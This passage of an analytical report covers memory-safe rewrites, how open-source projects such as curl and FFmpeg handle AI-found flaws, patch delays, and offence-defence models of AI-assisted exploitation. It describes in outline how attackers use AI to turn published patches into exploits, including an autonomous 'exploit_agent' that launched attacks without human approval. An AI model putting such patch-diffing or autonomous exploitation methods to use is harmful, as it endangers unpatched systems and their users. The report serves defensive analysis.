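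About 4% of Bun's Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries that were not ported. Within those limits, the results look good. Building the same project 2,000 times in one process used 6.7 GB of memory in the last Zig version and 0.6 GB in the Rust version. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the memory leaks and a connection failure it had seen in the old version did not recur. But the 11-day figure excludes a lot of work. Version 1.4, the first official release in Rust, is dated 20 August in the announcement by Bun (2026), three months after the merge.

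### Android and the case for rewriting old code

Android has reduced its memory-safety flaws mainly by changing the language of new code. Google began to prioritise memory-safe languages in Android in 2019, and memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share of Android's vulnerabilities dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

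Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, against about 1,000 for its older C and C++. The estimate is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, an overflow in an image library that Google caught before release. Researchers have also had less time to search the Rust code, but even fifty undiscovered flaws would leave its vulnerability rate at about a hundredth of that for C and C++. Rust's `unsafe` blocks also seem to have far fewer flaws than the older code. They make up about 4% of the Rust, or 200,000 lines, and would contain about 200 flaws at the C and C++ rate.

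Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

These figures are an argument against translating everything. Old code tends to become safer as people find and fix its flaws, so most of the benefit comes from writing new code in a safe language and leaving existing code as it is. AI weakens this argument somewhat, because agents have found flaws that had been in OpenSSL since 1998 and in Chrome for more than 13 years, and attackers with similar agents can too. The strongest candidates for rewriting are therefore old components that read untrusted data. Google has already replaced Chromium's code for reading PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions.

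For other old code, the choice depends on how much protection is worth the trouble:

| Route | Protection | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler-enforced bounds | Stops overflows in annotated C code | Annotating and testing each part, plus some slowdown | Wrong annotations crash the program on valid input |
| Hardened C++ library | Stops overflows in data held by the standard library | About 0.3% in performance at Google | Harmless old mistakes become crashes |
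| Translation into Rust | Stops overflows and use-after-free outside `unsafe` blocks | Model fees of about 2 cents a line for libgit2 and 31 cents for Bun, plus people's time | The program behaves differently, or gains new bugs |

The libgit2 translation cost less per line than Bun's, partly because the translated code did not work when the model finished. Most projects would do best to harden their existing code first, write new code in Rust, and translate only the most exposed parts.

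### What rewriting leaves behind

Memory safety doesn't prevent logic errors. Chen and colleagues left web and logic flaws out of their study because translation can't address them. If an online shop has a bug that shows customers each other's invoices, a perfect Rust translation would have the same bug. More than 80% of Android vulnerabilities are now something other than memory-safety flaws.

Firmware, the low-level software built into devices, is especially hard to rewrite. It often contains assembly code written for one particular chip, and Arvinte and Cornelius list its translation as an open problem. Vander Stoep considers firmware high-risk because it has extensive control over the device and many of the usual protections don't fit. A crash can also do more harm in an embedded device than on a server, which can restart a failed program within seconds. A bounds check that halts an industrial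 controller may also stop the machinery. Even a successful rewrite of a library doesn't protect a router already in someone's home unless the manufacturer builds new firmware and the owner installs it.

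## Who reviews, pays for and installs the fixes?

Several people have to handle a patch before it protects anyone. AI has made it much easier to find flaws and draft patches, but people still do most of the work that follows, and Google employs few of them.

### One fix, step by step

The curl project makes a tool for transferring data over the internet and a library, libcurl, that other programs include. Daniel Stenberg, its founder, estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In October 2026 the project released a fix for one of its worst flaws in years, CVE-2026-92392. Stenberg's blog posts, including *Scrutinize our assessments*, give the dates.

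The flaw is a use-after-free error that a malicious server can trigger when someone uploads a file to it. The server cuts the upload short, and curl releases a block of memory but keeps an old pointer to it. Curl then stores data from the server in the same place and uses it as if it were the original data, so the server may be able to run code on the user's machine. Stenberg thinks a crash is much more likely, because the attack needs an upload of about the right size and depends on the memory layout, which differs between systems.

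The fix went through five steps:

1. In triage, the project decides whether a report is genuine and how serious the flaw is. Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic found this flaw with Anthropic's OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September, with a complete demonstration. The curl security team confirmed it within hours.
2. During repair and review, the maintainers settle on a patch, look for related mistakes, work out which versions contain the flaw and write a public advisory.
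3. The project then releases a new version. The team shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six for this flaw and published version 8.23.0 on 14 October, 29 days after the report.
4. Other software makers adopt the new version. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, said the project would warn Linux distributions (complete operating systems assembled from open-source parts) and its paying customers before the release. Other product makers learned the details on the same day as attackers.
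5. Finally, the owner or operator of each machine installs the update.

Companies that buy support contracts pay for the first three steps at curl, which lets Stenberg and some colleagues work on it full time. Many other projects have only volunteers. Product makers pay for adoption, while operators spend staff time on installation and deal with the interruptions. Stenberg points out that even a minor CVE creates work for security teams around the world. If 100,000 organisations each spent an hour on one, they would use about 50 years of working time.

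### Chrome: Google controls nearly every step

Google triages and fixes flaws in its Chrome browser and releases the updates, which its software delivers to users' computers. Google says that triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days in all.

AI has shortened the early steps. Triage used to take a person five minutes to more than half an hour per report. Now an automated system removes spam and duplicates, runs the demonstration on the affected versions, rates the severity and sends the report to the right developer. Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month. One agent then drafts several fixes, another criticises them and others write tests, before a developer reviews the result.

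Chrome's source code is public, so the patch gap opens as soon as a fix appears there. An ordinary change takes weeks to reach most users, so Google copies serious security fixes into the version people are already using and has released security updates every week since 2023. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes* that major versions would appear every two weeks instead of every four, starting with Chrome 153 on 8 September, partly because of the patch gap.

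For urgent flaws, the two-week cycle probably matters less than a pilot scheme for two security updates a week. A fix that is ready at a random moment waits an average of three and a half days for the next weekly update, but less than two days if there are two evenly spaced updates a week.

Chrome downloads updates in the background, but they take effect only when the browser restarts. Google says the wait for a restart can add significantly to the danger from n-days, though it doesn't say how long people typically wait. On macOS, Chrome often keeps running after the user closes every window. Since version 150, it restarts itself at that point if an update is ready. Google is working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. For now, someone who never closes the last window can delay a fix indefinitely, unless an employer forces the restart. Employers can also choose a slower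 release channel.

Even Google depends on outsiders for some of the work. Chrome and its related projects use more than 2,300 components from other developers, and about 1,700 of them reach users in some form. Google is starting to move all of Chrome's third-party components to automatic updates, but these help only after somebody has fixed the component.

### FFmpeg's dispute with Google

Volunteers write almost all of FFmpeg, a video library that Chrome uses. In 2025 they argued publicly with Google about who should repair the flaws Google's AI had found.

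The dispute began with a change in how Google announces flaws. Google's Project Zero had long given developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. If a fix came sooner, the team waited until 30 days after the fix was released. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would also reveal, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product it affected, without giving technical details.

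Willis was mainly concerned about the chips and drivers inside other companies' products. A chip maker may fix a flaw long before the phone makers that use the chip pass on the fix, and an early notice lets the phone makers know a fix is coming. Early notice makes sense when each company in the chain has paid staff, but FFmpeg had a handful of volunteers, and the same notice started a public countdown for them.

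Some of the twenty vulnerabilities that Google credited to Big Sleep in August were in FFmpeg. That month Niedermayer (2025), an FFmpeg developer, told colleagues that the project had 17 open security flaws and 57 open issues of all kinds in OSS-Fuzz, and that the rate seemed to be rising. He mentioned Big Sleep's reports as a new source and said the steady stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late.

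The dispute became widely known in the autumn, over a flaw in FFmpeg's code for a video format used in the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the flaw affected only the first 10 to 20 frames of the game's video. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, called the report "CVE slop" and asked whether very rich companies should use AI to find flaws in "people's hobby code" and then leave volunteers to fix them. They wanted Google to send patches with its reports or, according to WLUG's *FFmpeg To Google*, to fund the project.

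PiunikaWeb (2025) summarised the arguments for Google's position: Google did not create the flaws, attackers with similar AI would soon find them, and whoever writes software as widely used as FFmpeg has a duty to its users. According to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, Google's security team said its policy led to faster fixes, and Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argued that publishing information about flaws served the public.

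The age of the game is a weaker objection than it looks, because an attacker chooses which file to send. A program that opens every format FFmpeg supports could run the old code on a malicious video. The complaint about labour is stronger, because Google could afford to write the patches and makes money from products that contain FFmpeg. The number of bug reports alone doesn't explain the anger. Google (2014) celebrated more than a thousand FFmpeg fixes for bugs its researchers had found in just over two years of fuzzing. By 2025 the volunteers had a public deadline for each new report, a backlog and little money.

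Nick Wellnhofer made a similar complaint earlier in 2025. He maintained libxml2, a library that all the major browsers use, and said he spent hours a week on other people's security reports without pay. He stepped down as maintainer of a related library, libxslt, and later of libxml2.

AI companies have since begun to send patches. In April 2026, FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for working patches for a 16-year-old flaw, according to nicolaasjan's forum post *FFmpeg thanks Anthropic's Claude Mythos for real 16-year bug fix*. That July, Google started attaching CodeMender's patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports. This met part of FFmpeg's demand, but Kilian and Ingram's announcement covers flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds and doesn't mention Big Sleep's. They also concede that many maintainers have received AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth.

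### curl's flood of reports

In 2019, curl began rewarding people who found security flaws, and it paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed a surge of AI-generated nonsense and worse reports from people. According to LWN, he tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, and banning and publicly shaming offenders. Some people stopped admitting to using AI, and those he banned could open new accounts. He ended the rewards in January 2026.

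The reports then improved, but they also became more of a burden. In *The pressure*, a May 2026 post, Stenberg said curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Most were long, detailed and competent. For each one he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, write an advisory and correspond with the reporter. An AI-written patch helps with only one of these tasks, but Stenberg still asks reporters to include a patch because even an imperfect one helps the team understand the problem.

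Several AI companies have had their systems examine curl, with these results:

| Search | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities, plus about 20 other bugs | 1, of low severity |
| An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, 2026 | 45 | 5 |

The second row comes from Stenberg's weekly email, *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and the third from Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. He considered 36 of the scanner's 45 findings ordinary bugs. One of the others was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The searches still have some use despite the low rates, since ordinary bugs are worth fixing too. But when someone reports an ordinary bug as a vulnerability, the security team has to spend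 time on it before it can join the normal queue.

In May, Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos mostly marketing, although he said that AI tools were far better at finding flaws than older code analysers. In September, Anthropic's scanner found CVE-2026-92392, the first curl flaw since October 2023 that the project rated High. AI tools could therefore still find serious flaws in code that other AI tools had already searched several times.

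Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so they could rest. Companies with support contracts still got help, so Stenberg thought the pause might attract new customers, but none signed up. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected someone else to pay, or not known that their products contained curl.

Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report Low and Medium flaws in public. Over 90% of reports in recent years were below High. Stenberg hopes that more people will help to assess the reports and check the fixes. The developers merge each fix when it works but may not release it for several weeks, which gives attackers time to study the flaw. Stenberg calls this unfortunate and says he sees no way to avoid it. Google was spending money to narrow this patch gap in Chrome, while curl accepted a wider one for its less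 serious flaws because it lacked people.

### A power company with an old library

The 2025 Google DeepMind paper proposed working with power utilities to patch their software. An incident Stenberg described in 2026 shows one reason this is hard. A very large American power infrastructure company found a file called `libcurl.dll` on a Windows machine, and its security scanner warned that the file contained several known vulnerabilities. The company asked the curl project to update the file.

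The project couldn't, because thousands of Windows applications install their own copy of libcurl, and each application's maker may build the library differently. Microsoft includes curl in Windows but doesn't supply that file, so the file came from another application. If the power company swapped in a newer copy with the wrong settings, the application would probably crash. Stenberg advised the staff to find out which application used the file, because only that application's maker could safely replace it.

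Free fixes for the known flaws already existed, but the company would still have to identify the application, find its maker, persuade the maker to produce an update, test the update and install it. If the application helped to run equipment, installation might have to wait for a planned shutdown. If the maker had gone out of business, the company would have to replace the application or isolate the machine. This single case doesn't show how common the problem is, but any operator that buys software without its source code could face it.

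The closest thing Google offers utilities is the Fairwind Program, which gives operators of critical infrastructure access to a version of CodeMender. CodeMender could help a utility that writes its own control software. It wouldn't have solved the `libcurl.dll` problem, because it repairs source code and only the application's maker had the source code.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, has made a more specific promise about installation. It announced in June that Akrites, a newer industry project it runs, would help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers could strike (Linux Foundation, 2026). Pat Opet, the security chief of JPMorganChase, a founding member of Akrites, wants the project to measure its success by patches installed, not patches published. The number of patches installed would be a much better measure than the number of flaws found, but somebody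 would have to collect the figures from the operators.

### Who can use Google's tools

Google offers its AI repair tools on different terms to different groups:

| Tool | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| CodeMender patches through OSS-Fuzz | C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz | Free, with the maintainers deciding whether to accept each patch |
| CodeMender preview | Google Cloud customers | Commercial service with a choice of models at different costs |
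| CodeMender with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | A small set of governments and trusted partners | Limited pilot, which Google plans to widen |
| Mantis | Anyone | Open-source software |

According to Poireault, Google restricts access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, its specialised security model, because attackers could also use it. An open-source maintainer or a small company that sells software to a water utility can still receive patches that Google's systems have written, but can't run the model on their own code if they are outside the pilot.

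Google Cloud also leaves customers of the commercial version to compile, test and approve the patches themselves. They therefore need the source code, a working build and someone who can judge each patch, which a small utility is unlikely to have.

### Money and labour

Google and other companies have promised a lot of help to open-source projects since the FFmpeg dispute:

| Announced | Commitment | Who provides it |
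|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $12.5 million in grants for open-source security | Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| April 2026 | $100 million in computing for Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to Mythos | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Engineers, expertise and funding for Akrites, with no published total | About twenty organisations, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI |
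| 2026 | $5 billion for Project Lightwell, to secure open-source supply chains | IBM and Red Hat |

The $5 billion figure comes from a SecurityWeek headline, which doesn't show how much of the money is new or how much will reach outside projects. The totals also aren't comparable, because computing helps mainly with finding flaws and drafting patches and doesn't pay maintainers to review them.

The $12.5 million goes through two bodies at the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which plan to help maintainers cope with the reports. In the announcement (Linux Foundation, 2026), Four Flynn of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper, linked the grants to "society's collective resistance to cyber attacks", which is very close to the idea of societal readiness. Alpha-Omega's co-founder hopes to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands" of projects.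 Split evenly among 100,000 projects, the money would come to $125 each, so most projects can expect shared tools at best. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem.

Akrites is meant to supply some of the missing labour. Its members share a response team that gathers reports, removes duplicates and works privately with maintainers on fixes. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as its "maintainer of last resort". Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs, a founding member of Akrites, said that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of genuine open-source flaws found in recent months. He gave no source and his company sells products that address the problem, but the figure fits the accounts from curl and FFmpeg.

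Some open-source developers worry that another body will add to the confusion. On an Openwall (2026) mailing list, Albert Veli said Akrites seemed to duplicate the private list that already gives Linux distributions advance warnings, but another participant disagreed. The two groups could split the work usefully if Akrites produces fixes and the existing list distributes them. If they don't cooperate, a maintainer may have to deal with both.

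### Who has to fix what by law

Volunteers who give software away generally have no legal duty to repair it, and open-source licences usually disclaim liability. The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act places the duty to repair on manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU, and gives lighter duties to foundations and similar bodies that support commercial open-source software.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a vulnerability in their products. They must send more details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and provide free security updates. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they will have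 to tell the maintainer and share any fix they have written. This is close to what FFmpeg's developers asked of Google, but it applies only to flaws in components of a manufacturer's own products, not to everything its researchers find.

The act would only partly help with a case like `libcurl.dll`. The application's maker would have to supply a corrected version if it sold the product in the EU. But products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the maker substantially changes them, and industrial software often stays in use for many years. The act also doesn't require the customer to install the update. A separate EU directive, NIS2, requires power and water companies to manage cyber risks, including vulnerabilities, but doesn't set a deadline for each patch.

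In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA can order federal civilian agencies to install fixes. According to a news item in ThreatCluster's *Google Introduces Two-Week Release Cycle for Chrome Updates* (2026), CISA gave them until 11 October 2026 to patch five flaws that the hacking group Flax Typhoon had used. CISA can only advise private utilities. Separate mandatory standards require power companies to check for new security patches for their more important grid systems at least every 35 days, then install each relevant patch within another 35 days or write a plan for limiting the risk without it. A company can therefore comply while running software with a publicly known flaw for ten weeks, or longer with such a plan. These standards don't cover water companies.

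Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also mainly advises, while regulators enforce security rules for power and water companies. The centre backs the Cyber Essentials certification scheme, which requires organisations to fix serious flaws within 14 days of a fix being released. Certification is voluntary unless a customer or government contract requires it.

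## Are software defenders keeping pace with attackers who use AI?

AI can also speed up attackers, which makes slow installation of patches matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives software for detecting vulnerabilities as an example of a defensive technology that may speed up attacks too, and treats the net effect as an open question.

### When both sides get better at finding flaws

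Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that the balance between offence and defence can change as both sides spend more. Writers on war often describe it as a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1 if an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million. But a wall along half a border is of little use because the attacker can go round it, so a wall along the whole border may be worth far more than twice as much.

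They applied the same idea to software. Suppose a program has N flaws. Over some period the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw becomes a zero-day for the attacker if the defender has missed it. The defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

A × (N − D) / N

The formula holds until one side has found all the flaws. Here are the results for a program with ten flaws when both sides put in equal effort:

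| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Zero-days the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both get better tools for finding software flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two people who each find a few flaws at random will seldom find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, who will already have found most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In a program with ten flaws, a tool that doubles both sides' finds from two to four raises the attacker's average number of zero-days (flaws only the attacker has found) from 1.6 to 2.4, but one that doubles their finds from five to ten reduces it to zero.

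Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so nobody can say for sure which half of the table it belongs in. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, although people using similar AI tools may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favours the defender, because the defender can fix a flaw that both sides know about. Only one of the seven flaws that OpenSSL published in April 2026 was reported by both AISLE and Anthropic, which suggests that the overlap is modest so far. But nobody else can report a flaw once a project has fixed it, so the true overlap could be larger.

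The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defence would have a decisive advantage in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than developers introduced new ones. AI is adding a lot of new software to search. Google counted more than 1,500 new vulnerabilities in AI-related software in 2026, half of them in programs that coordinate AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers have so far used only a handful of these.

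The least realistic assumption is that a flaw stops being dangerous when the defender finds it. Suppose defenders fix only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. In the program with ten flaws, the attacker then gains 3.75 zero-days when each side finds five and 5 when each side finds all ten. Whenever defenders fix half or less of what they find, the attacker's gain never falls, however good the tools become. If Varun Badhwar's estimate of under 5% for recent open-source flaws is even roughly right, and stays so, better AI would keep helping attackers against that software long after defenders had found every flaw.

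*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the related objection that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps defenders only if companies invest in defence as attackers invest in attack. If only the attacker invests, the attacker gains, whatever the shape of the curve.

### What the formula leaves out

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, searched the literature for arguments that one side has a natural advantage in cyber conflict. He found nine for defenders and nine for attackers, considered how AI might change each, and concluded there was no single answer. He called his assessments preliminary.

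Arguments in defenders' favor include that they build the systems being attacked, that they can watch their own networks, and that attacks take time. Software makers also see new code before anyone else, and Chrome's daily AI checks depend on this early access. But attackers can choose whom to attack and when. Defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running, so they can't install patches without testing them.

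Attackers need only one success, and they must get through all the defences, but these arguments apply to different stages of an attack. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines open to the internet, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. The chance that at least one does is over 99%, so the attacker will almost certainly get in. But if there are three more barriers between that machine and the company's valuable data, and the attacker gets past each one half the time, the chance of reaching the data is only about one in eight.

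AI could help attackers a great deal here without any dramatic breakthrough. If it raised their success rate at each of the three barriers from 50% to 80%, their chance of reaching the data would rise from one in eight to about one in two. The gains would compound in the same way for the defender if AI made each barrier stronger.

Lohn also warns that people measure the balance in different ways, such as by money spent, damage done or the power to threaten a rival. One measure can improve while another gets worse. Even the cost of an attack is uncertain, since published estimates for offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude. The statistics below mostly count flaws that attackers have used, so they measure attackers' activity rather than the harm they did.

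### How long machines stay exposed

Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* compares an attacker's study of a published patch to a game of spot the difference. The task suits AI because there is little to read. Finding an n-day (a flaw that has already been patched) takes only the old and new versions and the maker's notes, while finding a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the maker) may require searching a whole program.

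A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the attacker's speed matters compared with the defender's. Suppose a company releases a patch on day 0, and every 30 days owners install it on half of the machines that still need it. After t days, the share still without the patch is 2^(−t/30). If an exploit appears on day 5, that share is 89%. Adding up the shares for all later days gives (30 / ln 2) × 0.89, or an average of about 39 days of exposure per machine, including machines patched before the exploit appeared.

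| Time to patch half the remaining machines | Exploit appears | Machines exposed that day | Exposed days per machine to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 5 | 89% | 39 |
| 30 days | Day 1 | 98% | 42 |
| 7 days | Day 5 | 61% | 6 |
| 7 days | Day 1 | 91% | 9 |
| 30 days | 7 days before the patch | 100% | 50 |
| 7 days | 7 days before the patch | 100% | 17 |

When owners patch slowly, an attacker who uses AI to write the exploit four days sooner increases exposure by only about 10%. Owners who patch in a quarter of the time cut exposure by more than 80%. At least by this measure, defenders have much more to gain from installing patches faster than attackers have from writing exploits faster.

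Some machines never receive a patch, like the one at the power company whose copy of curl nobody could safely replace. If owners never patch one machine in ten, average exposure in the first year after an exploit on day 5 rises from 39 days to about 71. With the faster patching, it rises from 6 days to about 42. Nearly all the exposure in the second case comes from the unpatched tenth, so patching the other machines even faster would hardly help.

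Speed also matters more if attackers can reach every vulnerable machine at once. Then the share of machines exposed on the first day matters, not the number of days they stay exposed. With an exploit on day 1, that share is 98% for the slow owners and 91% for the fast ones. An attacker whose AI agents can scan the internet and attack without supervision comes closer to this case than one who works by hand.

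A patch alone may not remove an attacker who has already broken in. For that reason, in September 2026, after Citrix fixed two zero-days in its NetScaler network equipment, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal urged customers to look for signs of a break-in before patching, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

### What a time-to-exploit of minus seven days means

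Time-to-exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation, and it is negative when exploitation comes first. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Czarniak (2026) cites a mean of minus seven days from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report and explains that attackers often exploit vulnerabilities a week before a patch exists.

The mean doesn't show that attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists. If they exploited eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 55 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though quick patching would have helped with eight of the ten. A few zero-days that attackers used secretly for months can lower the mean a lot. The median would be more useful, along with the share of flaws that attackers used before a patch existed. The figure also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are a tiny minority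 of all flaws.

It is also weak evidence about AI. In *M-Trends*, published in March 2026, Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", according to Hindustan Times. Zero-days gave attackers a head start before language models could write exploits.

The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future put the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw at 72 hours in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026. Mandiant's figure is negative, so the two firms can't be measuring the same thing. But a company that compared Leslie's figures with its own patching schedule could sensibly conclude that it has about a day to patch a flaw.

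### The flaws attackers used in 2026

The most detailed figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in the whole of 2025. The last two rows of this table come from subtracting or dividing Google's published figures:

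| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 10.5 | 18 |
| Exploited zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited n-days | 2.5 | 7 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Exploited n-days nearly tripled, while zero-days rose by about a third. Much of the rise in zero-days came in August, when there were 22, compared with an average of just over nine a month in the previous seven months. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches than to search for new flaws. The pattern fits this explanation, but they don't claim to have proved it.

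Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that AI is not yet good enough to find many important ones or that attackers are finding them and keeping them secret (*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, 2026). He thought the second less likely because so many security researchers are searching with the same kind of AI. But a zero-day can stay secret for a long time, so the figures for 2026 may rise as investigators discover old break-ins.

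Monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but attackers exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The 2025 share was probably slightly higher, but below 0.28%, based on the US National Vulnerability Database's count. Attackers therefore seem to have exploited about the same small share of a much larger number of vulnerabilities.

The Business Times, however, reported that as of late July the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities showed no rise in 2026, despite the surge in discoveries. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro said the numbers didn't support the "doom and gloom prophets". August's zero-days came after this comparison, but they can't explain the whole disagreement. Google's monthly average could have stayed at its 2025 level through July only if about 67 of the 141 exploited vulnerabilities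 fell in August. More likely, Google and the US government require different evidence before counting a flaw as exploited. It is therefore uncertain how much exploitation has increased.

Neither count includes the number of victims, so a flaw that spies used against one embassy counts the same as one that criminals used against a thousand hospitals.

### The flaws AI finds

Google also compared the vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered with all the others. Half of the AI-found flaws allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Remote code execution lets an attacker run code on a machine from elsewhere. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws Medium Risk and 39% Low Risk, while it rated 28% of the others Medium Risk and 69% Low Risk.

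Google's analysts think the difference largely reflects where researchers point their agents, which is often at infrastructure and code that guards important privileges. A person who searched only in those places would also find more serious flaws than someone who searched everywhere, so the difference doesn't show that AI is better than people at finding dangerous flaws. The comparison is also incomplete because vulnerability records have no standard label for AI discoveries, and cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without recording them publicly.

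An AI research agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which companies use to support and manage computers. After the flaw became public, one group of attackers exploited it within four days, and five more did so within seven, according to Help Net Security. If owners had installed the patch at the slower speed in the illustration above, about 91% of the machines would still have been exposed on the fourth day.

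Whether the AI agent helped the attackers depends on whether they would have found the flaw themselves. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers would rarely find the same flaws as defenders, and that searching for flaws therefore does little to protect anyone. A later study supported his view that such overlap is rare but did not settle the matter.

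The exposure calculation gives a rough estimate of when publishing a patch reduces exposure. If attackers found a flaw first and used it secretly for a year, every machine would be exposed for 365 days. If defenders find it first and publish a patch, each machine is exposed for an average of 39 days after an exploit appears. Publishing therefore reduces total exposure unless it makes exploitation more than about nine times as likely. If attackers are certain to use a flaw once it is public, defenders should look for it when there is at least an 11% chance that attackers would otherwise have found it.

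Many flaws probably fell short of that threshold when attackers had to search by hand. AI makes searching easier, which makes rediscovery more likely and strengthens the case for finding flaws first. But attackers tend to use a secret zero-day against a few chosen targets and a public flaw against anyone who hasn't patched, so a day of exposure may do more harm after publication than before. Installing patches faster helps whichever effect is larger. If owners patched at the faster speed, the 39 days would fall to six and the threshold from 11% to under 2%.

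### Exploits that AI wrote

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack. It let someone who already had a user's password get past two-factor authentication on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems.

Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained many textbook-style explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. Google's analysts had "high confidence" that AI had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, and they did not think the model was Gemini. The made-up score is good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

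The first known AI-built zero-day exploited a mistake in logic. A developer had written an exception into the code that trusted certain requests when it shouldn't have. Ordinary fuzzing, translation into Rust and the OSS-Fuzz version of CodeMender don't fix such flaws, so much of Google's hardening work addresses a different kind of mistake.

Google says that its "proactive counter discovery may have prevented" the attack. "May have" is appropriately cautious, since Google couldn't know whether the criminals would have carried out their plan. Google worked with the software's maker to get the flaw fixed. Some accounts credit Big Sleep with the discovery, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* mentions Big Sleep only in a separate passage on defensive tools.

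In September the group had not yet seen attackers use a fully automatic system against real targets, but its report of 16 November described one, found on a server that the system's operator had left open to the internet. The system, called exploit_agent, monitored patches for popular web applications, worked out what each had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without a person's approval. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

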